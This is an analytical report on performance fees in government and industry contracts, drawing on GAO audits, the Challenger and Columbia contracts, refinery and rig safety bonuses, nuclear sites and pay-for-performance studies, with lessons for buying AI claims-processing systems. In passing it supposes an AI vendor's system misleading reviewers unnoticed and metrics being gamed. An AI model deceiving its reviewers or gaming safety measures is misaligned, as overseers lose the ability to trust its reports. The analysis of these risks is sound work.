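GAO drew a probability sample of 93 contracts from 597 Defense Department contracts with award fees, incentive fees or both. All were active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003 and included at least one action worth $10 million or more. GAO read the contract files, asked the officials in charge a standard set of questions, and obtained payment records for 63 of the 66 contracts with award fees.

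GAO estimated from these records that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees, and that the median contract had paid 90% of the available fee. In the median evaluation period, the contractor earned 93%. Contractors received 70% or less of the available fee in only 9% of periods, and nothing in 1%.

So a poor rating usually cost a contractor little. In more than nine periods out of ten, a contractor that fell short of the median lost less than 23% of the pool. In the earlier example of the claims contract, that would be $230,000 a year, while being careful cost the vendor $500,000 a year. At these payout rates, the fee would rarely make care worthwhile, even if the agency's officials saw everything the system did.

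Rollover, which moved unearned fee into a later period, reduced the penalty further. About 52% of award-fee contracts used it, giving contractors another chance at an estimated $669 million. On average, officials rolled over 86% of the unearned fee. If the claims vendor missed $200,000, it would get a second chance at $172,000 and, at the usual 93%, earn about $160,000 of that. It would lose about $40,000 and receive the rest late. A contractor that expects rollover has less reason to do well in the current period, although the larger pool strengthens its incentive in the next one. Officials defended rollover as a way to keep leverage over the contractor.

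Most of the contracts also paid a significant part of the fee for work that their plans called "acceptable, average, expected, good, or satisfactory", although the purpose of award fees under the regulations was to motivate excellence. Under some plans, contractors received these ratings without meeting all of the contract's minimum requirements.

GAO's main charge was that the department paid fees regardless of outcomes. Its principal evidence was four large development programmes.

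| Programme | Growth in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to the main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High (satellites) | 99.5% | Over 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

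The Comanche programme was cancelled in 2004. The contract for the infrared satellites had an unusually large fee pool, 20% of the contract's value, yet the satellites' development cost almost doubled.

The figure for the Joint Strike Fighter is 100% even though its contractor did not earn the full fee in every period. GAO left unearned fee out of the total available whenever the contractor might still earn it through rollover, and this programme rolled over all of its unearned fee. The department pointed out that it had no obligation to offer that money again.

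The phrase "regardless of outcomes" is also slightly too strong, because troubled programmes were rated lower, though only a little lower. They accounted for 52% of the award-fee dollars available in the sample but 46% of the dollars paid. If both totals cover the same periods, the share of available fee paid to these programmes was about a fifth lower than the share paid to the other contracts.

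### Were cost and schedule the right test?

Defenders of award fees can reply that GAO judged them by the wrong criteria. The regulations reserved these fees for work where officials could not set objective targets for cost, schedule or technical performance, but GAO judged the fees largely by cost, schedule and delivered capability. One Navy shipbuilding contract based half of its award money, $28 million, on things like how responsive the contractor was, how good its proposals were and whether its data arrived on time. A contractor could do well on all of these even if the ship was late for other reasons.

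GAO accepted that the department's conduct affected the results. Programmes often began with unrealistic estimates, unstable requirements and immature technology, and a competent contractor on a badly planned programme might deserve a high rating. Officials believed that award and incentive fees had improved performance on about 77% of the contracts. They said award fees had drawn more attention from the contractor's managers.

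The department also defended paying part of the award fee for satisfactory work. About 60% of its cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee, which is a fixed fee paid whatever the contractor's rating. The award fee was then often the contractor's only profit, and a contractor that did what it had promised could reasonably expect some profit. GAO answered that a base fee could provide that profit. The defence is even weaker for fixed-price contracts, because the price already includes a normal profit. Yet six of the eight fixed-price contracts with award fees in the sample paid at least half the fee for satisfactory work. The claims contract would also be a fixed-price contract with an award fee.

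The reply weakens GAO's case that the fees failed. GAO had no comparison group, so it could not say how the same programmes would have gone without them. But the reply doesn't explain why the ratings varied so little. Contractors surely differ in how well they manage and communicate, and honest ratings should differ too. The department could not show that the fees had worked either, since it did not track how much it paid in fees.

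Criteria like responsiveness carry a further risk for a buyer of safety, because officials see directly how a vendor treats them. A vendor that returns calls promptly and writes tidy reports may well earn a better rating than one that annoys everybody by delaying a release to fix a weakness that no claimant has yet exploited.

Tying the fee to an outcome did make officials stricter. The Airborne Laser contractor had received 95% of its available fee despite a series of cost increases and delays. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the fee plan around a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed that deadline and received none of the $73.6 million available. But by May 2004 the contract's cost ceiling had already risen from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion, an increase of more than twenty times the lost fee, and its term had grown by more than three years.

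### What the reforms changed

The department responded to GAO by restricting rollover in 2006. In 2007 it barred award fees for unsatisfactory work and capped the fee for satisfactory work at 50% of the pool. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2009) then required agencies to link award fees to cost, schedule and technical performance, to pay nothing when overall performance was below satisfactory, and to document each decision. The revised regulation also prohibited rollover.

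GAO's 2009 review of 645 evaluation periods in 100 contracts at five agencies found that the department's changes had already had some effect. Only 4% of the defence programmes in the sample still used rollover, and GAO estimated that limiting it would save over $450 million on eight programmes by October 2010. The Joint Strike Fighter programme had begun to use formulas for about 30% of its fee pool. Its contractor scored lower on those criteria than it had before, and the programme paid almost $29 million less in under two years. These savings show that officials had become stricter, but they don't show that contractors did better work.

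Other agencies had made less progress. One contract for maintaining a Medicare claims-processing system, which was fairly similar to the claims contract, let the contractor earn up to 49% of the fee for unsatisfactory performance. Under the scoring method used by the Energy Department's Office of Science, a contractor could earn 84% of the fee for performance below expectations.

Payout rates hardly changed. The Defense Department's analysis for 2007 found a median of 93%, the same as GAO's earlier figure for the median period. The medians were 91% at the Energy Department, 95% at Health and Human Services and 83% at Homeland Security. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017) examined nine completed Defense Department contracts that were awarded after the reforms and carried only award fees. All nine prohibited rollover, and GAO found no fees for unsatisfactory work, but contractors still earned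 90% of the available fee on the eight contracts with usable records. The sample is too small to represent the whole department, but it shows that officials could follow the new rules and still pay about as much as before, because the rules limited what each rating was worth and left officials free to give a higher rating.

The department also shifted its spending from award-fee contracts towards incentive-fee contracts between 2005 and 2015, and in 2011 it told contracting officers to use objective criteria wherever possible. Incentive-fee formulas, which a later section examines, did not guarantee a useful result either. In GAO's 2017 sample, one Navy contractor earned $479,203 for holding a design review on time, but the Navy never received the system it wanted and had spent $98.5 million when the contract ended early.

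The regulation required agencies to collect data on fees and evaluate their effect, but nobody could say which kind of fee worked better. The Defense Department gathered data twice a year on its larger incentive contracts but stopped in 2015. Officials told GAO that collecting the data was burdensome and that the department had not used the results.

The 2024 audit by the DoD Inspector General was more favorable about how well officials justified the fees they paid. It covered 27 cost-plus-award-fee contracts worth an estimated $31.8 billion, of which 21 had paid fees by the end of fiscal year 2022. For 18 of the 21, the files contained enough evidence to justify the payment, meaning that officials had watched the work, recorded what they saw and followed the award-fee plan. The audit did not test whether the fees changed what contractors did.

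The administration of the contracts was much worse. Officials broke at least one federal or departmental rule on 21 of the 27. On 14 contracts, they sent ratings after the 45-day deadline. One letter rating work on a ship came 234 days after the period ended, about a year into the planning and maintenance of the next ship. Such a late rating can still reward or punish the contractor, but it can do little to steer the work. On ten contracts, officials failed to keep the required 40% of the fee pool for the last period, and on one they had only 9.7% left. Air Force officials paid another contractor its full fee of nearly $2 million for a period when the contract had no award-fee plan.

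The rules changed again in 2026. The rewritten Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* keeps the award-fee board and the fee-determining official, and still defines rollover. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026) has required defence contracting officers to use the rewritten part since March 16. The new approval rule for large contracts that aren't fixed-price matters more, because 94% of award-fee contracts in fiscal year 2008 were cost-reimbursement contracts. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at $100 million for the Defense Department and $35 million for NASA, and exempts research and development. The rule also applies to existing contracts that had at least 18 months left to run on July 15, 2026.

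There is little evidence on how award fees perform on fixed-price contracts, which the new rules favour. GAO's 2017 sample had just three such contracts, whose contractors earned 74%, 77% and 100% of the fee.

### Why judges are lenient

Poor training and confusion about the rating scale don't seem to explain the high ratings. Officials who answered GAO's 2005 questionnaire reported that board members had received training for about 88% of award-fee contracts, and that for 95% the plan described the ratings in enough detail to tell them apart. The officials were describing their own procedures, so these figures may be too high.

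Part of the explanation is that many board members and deciding officials assumed the contractor should earn the full fee unless they could point to specific failures, according to research that GAO reviewed. They were supposed to start at zero and ask what the contractor had done to earn the fee. The starting point matters a lot for safety, because if a vendor's system misleads reviewers without their noticing, a board that starts from the full fee has no failure to point to and pays in full.

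Ratings also bunch because officials learn to interpret the scale the way their colleagues use it. An Air Force contracting official told GAO that a contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated good, a rating that paid more than 85% of the fee on that programme. The programme's median payment over eight periods was 100% of the fee, although it regularly wrote to the contractor about room for improvement. Once nearly everyone receives 90%, an official who gives 70% seems to be making an accusation, even if 70% counts as good under the plan.

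A low rating takes more work to defend than a high one, because the contractor can argue its case before the board meets and appeal afterwards, while nobody appeals a high rating on the public's behalf. One satellite contractor that received no fee for unsatisfactory work wrote to ask the Air Force to add the lost $10 million to the next period's fee pool. The Air Force refused.

Officials can also override a low rating without adequately documenting why. In a case from the 2024 audit, an Air Force board recommended no fee for unsatisfactory performance, but the fee-determining official raised it to 50%, or $187,160, without adequate support in the file. After the DoD Inspector General objected, the Air Force reviewed the decision, concluded that it was appropriate, and added the missing documentation.

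Finally, the officials who judge a contractor also depend on it. On major weapons programmes, the board generally consists of programme office staff, who must keep working with the contractor and whose own programme looks worse if the contractor does badly. Homeland Security evaluators once described a contractor's communication as egregious but gave the contractor the lowest score that still earned a fee, reasoning that paying nothing would ignore its other work. They withheld the fee in later periods, when the contractor failed to respond.

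### When is a promise to pay for good work credible?

Economists have mostly worried about the opposite failure, in which a buyer promises a bonus for good work and then finds fault to avoid paying. Such a promise is a relational contract, so the buyer will keep it only if they have more to lose by breaking it than by paying. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy derived this condition in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), and Jonathan Levin generalized it in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003).

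Let *B* be the promised bonus and *S* the yearly joint surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain from the relationship compared with their next-best arrangement. Let *d* be the weight on next year's gains relative to this year's. Suppose the vendor has done good work and the year is over. The agency can pay *B*, or it can keep the money and lose the vendor's trust for good. Broken trust costs *dS* next year, *d*²*S* the year after, and so on, which adds up to *dS*/(1 − *d*). The promise is therefore credible only if

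*B* ≤ [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × *S*

With a surplus of $2 million a year and *d* = 0.9, the relationship can support a discretionary bonus of up to $18 million. With *d* = 0.3, it supports only $0.86 million, less than the $1 million fee in the claims contract. A vendor that understood this would doubt the promise and not work for the bonus.

The weight *d* depends on the agency's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. An agency that values next year's money at 95% of this year's and is 95% sure to renew has a *d* of about 0.9. If the agency must hold a new competition each year, and the vendor has a 32% chance of winning, *d* falls to about 0.3. The $1 million fee becomes credible when *d* reaches one third, which requires a renewal chance of about 35% if the agency is equally patient.

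The condition uses the joint surplus, not just the agency's share, because the two sides can shift surplus between them by changing the fixed price. If the agency gains too little from the relationship to be trusted, a lower fixed price gives it more to lose. Levin shows that the limit applies to the whole gap between the highest and lowest discretionary payments, so promising a penalty instead of a bonus does not avoid it.

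Baker, Gibbons and Murphy add that a good formula can undermine a judged bonus. After a broken promise, the two sides can carry on with a formula fee alone instead of parting. If that would still give them $1.9 million of the $2 million surplus, breaking the promise costs only $0.1 million a year. At *d* = 0.9 this supports a bonus of at most $0.9 million, so the $1 million fee is no longer credible. In this respect, judged fees are easiest to sustain where formulas work badly, because the two sides would lose more by falling back on a formula. A formula based on closed claims, for example, would be a poor substitute where safety matters.

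All this assumes that both sides can see whether the work was good. If only the buyer judges the work, it can always claim to be disappointed to avoid paying the bonus. Levin finds that the best contract then has just two levels of pay and ends the relationship after a bad rating. The buyer also loses something when the relationship ends, so it has no reason to give a bad rating just to save the bonus. The federal scale instead has five ratings, with finely graded percentages within them, and no rating automatically ends the contract.

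The models also assume that the buyer keeps any fee it withholds, but government officials do not. GAO explained in 2009 that unearned fee might go back to the Treasury, to other work under the contract or into a later period's fee pool. Because officials gain little personally by withholding a fee, whether or not the contractor earned it, their promise to pay is more credible than the formula implies, but their threat to withhold is less credible.

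The same arithmetic applies to that threat. Suppose giving a low rating burdens the official by *k* now, through paperwork, argument and strained cooperation, but benefits them by *g* in each later year because the vendor takes ratings seriously. The official has reason to be strict only if *k* is no more than *d*/(1 − *d*) times *g*. Someone who expects to change posts soon has a low *d*. The gain *g* may also be small, since most of the benefit of a safer claims system goes to claimants and taxpayers.

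A buyer's strongest threat may be to withhold future work rather than the fee. GAO cites studies going back to the 1960s that concluded that fees did little to control costs, partly because contractors could care more about winning future contracts than about extra profit on the current one. For the claims vendor, renewal at $10 million a year is worth much more than a $1 million fee. But the agency can credibly threaten not to renew only if another vendor could take over the work.

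## What happened when contracts put a price on safety itself?

In several contracts for the space shuttle, NASA set penalties for losing a vehicle, paid bonuses for successful flights and later made some fees depend on a safety score. It still lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Investigators read the contracts after both accidents, which left an unusually good record of the terms and what the contractors did under them.

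### The Challenger booster contract

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket motors in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through one of these joints and destroyed Challenger shortly after launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the joint had never worked as intended. By the time of the accident, hot gas had eroded or leaked past O-rings more than 25 times, and the rate had been rising since 1983.

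From 1980 to 1983, NASA paid Thiokol an award fee and consistently rated the company "Excellent-Plus" or "Superior". In July 1983, NASA switched to an incentive fee. The table combines terms from the committee's report and GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988).

| Event | Effect on Thiokol's fee |
|---|---|
| Costs below the target | Gains 60% of the saving, up to a limit |
| Costs above the target | Loses up to 40% of the overrun |
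| Late delivery | Loses $100,000–$200,000 per unit |
| All motors perform successfully | Gains 12.5%, paid in three stages |
| Motor failure that costs lives or the shuttle | Loses $10 million |
| Less serious mission failure | Loses $5 million |
| Damaged O-ring on a flight that returns safely | None |

The committee wrote that the contract paid strictly on the basis of costs, but GAO examined the contract files and also found the bonus for successful motors. The committee estimated that Thiokol could collect about $75 million, but that figure seems to cover most of Thiokol's profit on the contract, much of which didn't depend on cutting costs. Thiokol earned $47.8 million for work before the accident. Of this, $6.9 million was its share of a projected saving and $2.4 million was for the success of the first seven sets of motors. NASA's contracting officer later concluded that Thiokol had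 overstated its costs by about $2.2 million when the two sides agreed the price, so part of the saving wasn't real.

Suppose Thiokol had spent $5 million of the contract's budget on an early fix for the joint. It would have kept 60% of that money if it had saved it, so the fix would have reduced its fee by $3 million. A disaster would have cost it $10 million plus roughly $2.4 million in lost bonus. Based on the fee alone, the fix was worth making only if it cut the chance of disaster by at least about 24 percentage points. The required reduction was probably smaller, because NASA was already reimbursing Thiokol for redesigning the joint and paying it a fee on that work.

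Time was the other obstacle. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, clearly warned about the O-rings in July 1985, and his colleague Arnold Thompson proposed a short-term fix. Thompson told Congress that the fix would probably have delayed the hardware by a month or two. Thiokol apparently dismissed it quickly, and the House Committee on Science and Technology suspected that the delivery terms were part of the reason. The committee did not suggest that anyone would knowingly have launched an unsafe shuttle. Managers at both Thiokol and NASA had misjudged the danger, and a penalty for disaster has little effect on people who don't expect a disaster.

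The committee blamed NASA for these terms and did not fault Thiokol for collecting the fee. It thought paying for performance would have given Thiokol a far stronger reason to fix the joint, and pointed out that the contract had no penalty for problems in flight. But a penalty for every damaged O-ring would have given Thiokol a reason to find fewer of them. The committee had already found that Thiokol's quality representative had signed off on tests of how temperature affected the seals that nobody had performed.

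### How NASA collected its $10 million

NASA never formally imposed the penalty for losing Challenger. To do so, according to GAO, it would have had to show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications. NASA's lawyer at the Marshall Space Flight Center believed it could, but expected Thiokol to argue that the temperature requirements were ambiguous or that NASA had launched outside them. Thiokol might also have argued that NASA had waived the requirements by accepting the design. The two sides were negotiating a new production contract when Thiokol recommended the launch, and Thiokol could have claimed that NASA used the negotiations to put pressure on it.

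Millions of people had seen the accident on television, but it was still hard to turn into an enforceable claim. NASA and Thiokol settled in February 1987. Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million, and NASA agreed not to reach a formal conclusion about Thiokol's responsibility. Thiokol also agreed to do an estimated $505 million of redesign and recovery work at cost, with no fee. At the rate of about 6.2% that NASA paid on other work in that period, the fee would have been about $31 million, three times the amount Thiokol gave up in the settlement.

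Even so, the most Thiokol could earn under the contract rose slightly, from $84.4 million to $86 million, because the contract had grown. Thiokol expected later changes to raise the maximum to $109.2 million. For the remaining work, NASA also went back to an award fee, the type under which Thiokol had received its top ratings.

### Safety gates on the shuttle operations contract

In 1996 NASA handed much of the work of running the shuttle to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the company had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee, and it could keep 35% of any cost savings. The Congressional Budget Office (2003) adds that the company could earn no fee for cutting costs unless its safety exceeded expectations. The company would lose all its fees for a six-month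 period if NASA found it responsible for losing a shuttle or a life during a mission in that period.

These terms dealt with two faults of the booster contract. Savings now earned the contractor money only if safety was adequate, and the penalty for an accident grew with the fees at stake. But a gate works only if the buyer can tell when safety has fallen short, and NASA was checking less of the work itself. Before 1989, NASA accepted contractors' work on preparing a shuttle for launch only after about 44,000 inspections. According to the Congressional Budget Office, that number had fallen to around 22,000 before the new contract began, and a further effort in 1997 and 1998 cut it to around 8,500. Some of the inspections NASA gave up duplicated ones the contractor still did, but the cuts left NASA more dependent on the contractor to report on itself.

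*Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), from a working group of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes a different weakness in the contract's award fee. Operational safety and quality each counted for 20% of the score, management for 25%, and the use of small businesses for 15%. The contractor earned no fee if the total was below 61. However, a dozen or so NASA representatives each scored a different part of the work, and NASA averaged their scores, weighting them by each part's share of the budget.

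For April to September 2000, the representative for vehicle engineering gave the company a failing score of 60 because Columbia's overhaul was poorly managed and inspectors had missed corrosion. Vehicle engineering counted for 22% of the overall score, and the other scores raised the average to 79. The company earned over $21 million for the period, of which roughly $3.5 million corresponds to the failing work. Under a separate contract, that work would have earned no award fee.

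The same thing would happen with the claims contract if an agency put resistance to manipulation into a general score along with speed, courtesy and reporting. A vendor could fail the safety part and still receive most of the money. A gate on each part would prevent this, but a failing score would then cost the vendor more, and officials who already hesitate to give low ratings might hesitate more.

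United Space Alliance received its highest score, 91, and its first overall "Excellent" rating from NASA for the six months that ended in September 2002. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003.

### What the company lost after Columbia

Insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. During the flight, managers and engineers wrongly concluded that the foam strike did not threaten the crew. USA Today's *NASA docks contractor $45.2 million for Columbia* (2004) reports that the contractor, United Space Alliance, forfeited that amount, although NASA said the company had done nothing specific to cause the accident. A NASA official wrote that the company was "an integral member" of the team that had misjudged the shuttle's safety.

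The company's executives had offered to reduce the fee the previous summer so that nobody would benefit from the tragedy, according to their message to employees in SpaceRef's *Note to USA employees regarding performance fee decision* (2004). As with Thiokol, NASA got money back by agreement, without having to prove fault. Both companies depended on NASA for future work, and a buyer with less future work to offer might have had to go to court.

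The board's working group did not blame the accident on the contract. It wrote that it was "extremely difficult to assign any causal relationship to the contract structure", though it thought combining so many activities might have given the company conflicting priorities.

The foam came from a tank that Lockheed Martin built under a separate contract. That contract had a safety bonus as large as the one for on-time delivery, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes it as based on accidents, incidents and hours worked. This seems to measure how safe the work was for the company's employees. A factory where nobody got hurt could earn the bonus while making tanks that shed foam. The contract also had a bonus for successful flights, but as with the O-rings, a flight could succeed even if foam came off.

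### Counting injuries at Texas City and on Deepwater Horizon

The oil industry made the same substitution in staff bonuses. These are employment terms rather than contracts between a buyer and a seller, but the measurement problem is the same. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 final report that cost targets had determined half of the refinery's staff bonus and safety only a tenth. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the bonus was the rate of recordable injuries, broadly those needing more than first aid.

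The board concluded that managers had relied on a low injury rate that gave them a false picture of the danger of fires and explosions. Most recordable injuries involve things like falls, strained backs and cut hands. Handrails and gloves reduce these injuries but do nothing to prevent explosions. This explosion happened after operators restarting a unit with faulty instruments overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which a vent system released into the open. BP could improve its injury rate while putting off maintenance on the equipment that contained the liquid.

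Transocean's senior executives received about two-thirds of the safety bonus available to them for 2010, even though the company's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its annual statement to shareholders the following spring, the company acknowledged the deaths but described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It based this on its injury rate and on a measure of how severe its incidents could have been. After a public outcry, the executives promised their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

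The statements about 2010 may well have been statistically correct. Transocean had thousands of workers on many rigs, so 11 deaths on one rig barely affected a rate that counted a death and a broken finger as one case each. An AI vendor could produce a similar record by reporting how many small errors its system made per thousand claims. That rate might improve in the same year that someone used the system to steal millions.

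### How much does an injury rate tell a buyer?

Many companies use the recordable injury rate to choose contractors and set bonuses. The rate is usually the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021). They found that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random and that it had no discernible association with deaths. They advised companies not to use the rate to compare contractors or reward managers unless it was calculated over a very large number of hours.

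A small calculation shows why. Suppose two contractors each employ 100 people. The first has one recordable injury a year on average and the second has two, and injuries happen independently. The second contractor is twice as dangerous, but in 39% of years it will record no more injuries than the first, and in 18% it will record fewer. A buyer who chose the contractor with the better record last year, and tossed a coin when they tied, would pick the more dangerous one nearly 30% of the time.

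A bonus can make the injury rate a less accurate measure, since a worker who reports an injury may lose the whole crew its reward. In a 2009 GAO report, more than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed said that company officials or workers had pressed them to provide insufficient treatment in order to hide or play down an injury. This is good evidence that people manipulate injury records, but it does not show how much of the manipulation comes from bonuses, because companies also have insurance costs and inspections to think about. In 2012, GAO looked specifically at safety bonuses and found little research on whether they suppress reporting, although several experts believed that bonuses based on injury rates do.

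If bonuses for low injury counts do discourage reporting, the buyer loses early warnings as well as the money. Minor injuries and near misses can reveal hazards before they cause serious harm, and the seller's staff are usually the first to know about them. A contract might be safer if it rewarded reports, or how quickly the seller deals with them, instead of a low count. This could encourage trivial reports, but someone can check the reports that are filed.

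### Fees at two nuclear sites

A contract can also pay for resolving a safety question. At the Hanford site in Washington State, Bechtel was building the Waste Treatment Plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. One unresolved question was whether the plant's tanks would mix the waste well enough. Solids that settled could trap hydrogen or let plutonium build up. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at the subcontractor URS, said that Bechtel would earn a fee of millions of dollars if it closed this question by the end of June 2010. He objected that serious problems remained. URS removed him from the project within days of the deadline.

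The companies denied punishing Tamosaitis for speaking up, and URS later settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million without admitting fault. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, investigated and reported in 2011 that the project's safety culture was flawed. The Energy Department stopped work on parts of the plant in 2012, while questions about mixing were still open.

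If Tamosaitis was right about the fee, the Energy Department tied it to whether Bechtel declared the question closed by a certain date. The department could verify that, but it needed to know whether the tanks would work. A deadline fee also costs more to lose as the date approaches, which is when an engineer's late objection is least welcome. Agencies could make the same mistake with an AI vendor by paying it to "complete" a safety evaluation by the launch date.

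At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the government cut the contractor's fee after an accident. In February 2014, a drum of the laboratory's waste burst in an underground repository and released radioactive material. Workers had packed the waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, then paid the contractor about $6 million of the roughly $63 million available for the year. It also took back a one-year contract extension the contractor had already earned.

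This penalty was much harsher than most award-fee contractors ever face, and it shows that officials can withhold nearly the whole fee when a failure is too public to dispute. The contractor later lost the chance of further extensions, and a new consortium took over the laboratory in 2018. The University of California was a partner in both the old contractor and the new consortium.

### Did any of this change what sellers did?

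United Space Alliance is the clearest case of a contractor accepting a loss for the sake of safety. In July 1999, damaged wiring caused a short circuit on Columbia five seconds after liftoff and cut power to two of its engine-control computers. The company then inspected the shuttles' wiring more thoroughly, which delayed later launches. FlightGlobal reported that each delay would cost the company about $3 million, and quoted an executive saying that the company had known this when it decided on the inspections.

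According to NASA's records, United Space Alliance forfeited three fees, worth $8.7 million in total, because of workmanship damage to wiring. The terms worked well in that the company paid for faults in its own work. But at least part of the penalty was for launching late, and a company that had looked less carefully for damage might have launched on time and kept the money. United Space Alliance looked anyway, so something else must have mattered more to it than these fees. Perhaps it was the much larger cost of losing a shuttle, the hope that its contract would be renewed, or the fact that its employees knew the astronauts.

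Buyers also seem to have changed how they paid contractors. By 2003 NASA no longer paid the maker of the solid rocket motors extra for keeping costs below target. Programme officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that this was deliberate, because they feared that further staff cuts would make flights riskier. Half of the contract's award fee now depended on safety and quality work. The motors did not cause another disaster, but NASA had also redesigned the joint that failed, so their record can't show what the new fee terms achieved.

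Investigators examine contracts closely only after something has gone wrong, and the cost bonuses and deadlines they find also exist in many contracts without accidents. Ten sets of motors flew under the Thiokol terms, and only one of those flights ended in disaster. The House Committee on Science and Technology gave less weight to the fee than to years of poor technical decisions and to pressure, which Congress had helped to create, for 24 flights a year. None of these investigations compared similar contracts with and without a penalty or a safety gate, including those where nothing happened, so they cannot show whether either one prevents accidents.

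## When have performance-based contracts improved quality, and when were they gamed?

Researchers in other fields have made the comparisons that the accident investigations lacked. The most encouraging one involves aircraft engine contracts that pay for reliability, which is close to what a buyer of AI means by robustness.

### Paying for engines that fly

Under a time-and-materials contract for engine maintenance, an airline pays the manufacturer for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so the manufacturer earns money from frequent failures. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays a fee for every hour the engine flies and the manufacturer covers the maintenance, so frequent failures cost the manufacturer money.

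*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) uses Rolls-Royce records to compare engine reliability under time-and-materials and performance-based contracts. A 2009 draft of the paper covers 763 engines belonging to 62 customers between July 2002 and July 2007. It measures reliability as the average flying time between removals of an engine from the aircraft for repair or maintenance. Engines on time-and-materials contracts averaged 3,712 hours, while those on performance-based contracts averaged 3,369.

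However, the customers had chosen their own contracts, and an airline that works its engines hard has more to gain from an hourly fee. Guajardo and colleagues therefore estimated two equations together. One predicts a customer's choice of contract from the engine model and fleet size, and the other predicts flying time between removals from the contract and the engine's model and age. Customers who favored the hourly fee more than the first equation predicted also tended to have engines that were removed sooner than the second predicted. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated in the draft that the performance-based contract added about 790 flying hours between removals, or a little over a fifth. In the published version, they put the gain at 25–40%.

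The whole result depends on that correction. In the draft, the 90% confidence interval runs from 32 to 1,548 hours once it allows for similarities among engines with the same owner. The method also assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract. If large airlines look after their engines better for other reasons, the estimate is too high. The study is reasonable evidence that the contracts helped, but much weaker evidence of how large the gain was.

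An engine's reliability is unusually easy to put into a contract because aircraft records show how long the engine has flown, which leaves little to dispute. A grounded wide-body jet can cost an airline hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and the manufacturer also loses its hourly fee. The manufacturer might be tempted to leave a worn engine on the wing, but mandatory checks at fixed intervals limit that. The published version found signs that manufacturers did more scheduled maintenance and took more care each time, although the contract rewarded that care only indirectly, because it kept the engines flying.

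An AI vendor could earn a similar fee for every hour its claims system was available, which would give the vendor a good reason to prevent crashes. But an engine that fails usually has to come off the aircraft, whereas a claims system that somebody has manipulated keeps running, and the vendor still earns the fee.

### What British doctors did with unrewarded care

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on about 150 indicators of quality. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the scheme to test the multitask problem. They tracked 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme rewarded, in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years up to 2002–03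 and compared the projection with what the practices later did.

| Activity | First year of the scheme, compared with trend | Third year, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurements, such as blood pressure checks | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Unrewarded measurements | +0.3 points | −5.6 points |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 points | −1.7 points |

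The differences are in percentage points of eligible patients. The first-year differences for unrewarded care are too small to distinguish from zero, so an evaluation that stopped after a year would have shown large gains and no neglect. After the first year, unrewarded care continued to improve, but more slowly than before.

The projected trends deserve some suspicion, because the scheme started everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. Among patients with coronary heart disease, the share with a recorded blood sugar test had risen from 27.5% to 52.6% in two years, and the trend put it at 95.5% by 2006–07. The actual share was 85.9%, which counts as a shortfall even though such rapid growth was bound to slow as it neared 100%. But that limit can't explain every shortfall. Cholesterol tests for patients with peripheral arterial disease reached 53.7%, against a projected 63.8%.

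The results for individual indicators are more reassuring about safety than the averages. Six of the ten unrewarded prescribing indicators concerned drugs that doctors should avoid giving, such as beta blockers for patients with asthma. Only one of the six fell significantly below its trend, by 0.3 points. The large shortfalls were in things doctors had to remember to do, such as treating osteoporosis, which was 12.8 points below trend. Leaving a dangerous drug off a prescription takes hardly any time, so it may not compete with the rewarded work for doctors' time. By the same reasoning, a bonus for closing claims might do little harm to a safeguard that takes the vendor no effort to keep, but more harm to regular attack testing, which takes engineers' time.

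*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median rewarded indicator was 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three. The review's figures for unrewarded care all come from the study by Doran and colleagues, so they don't add independent evidence that this care was neglected.

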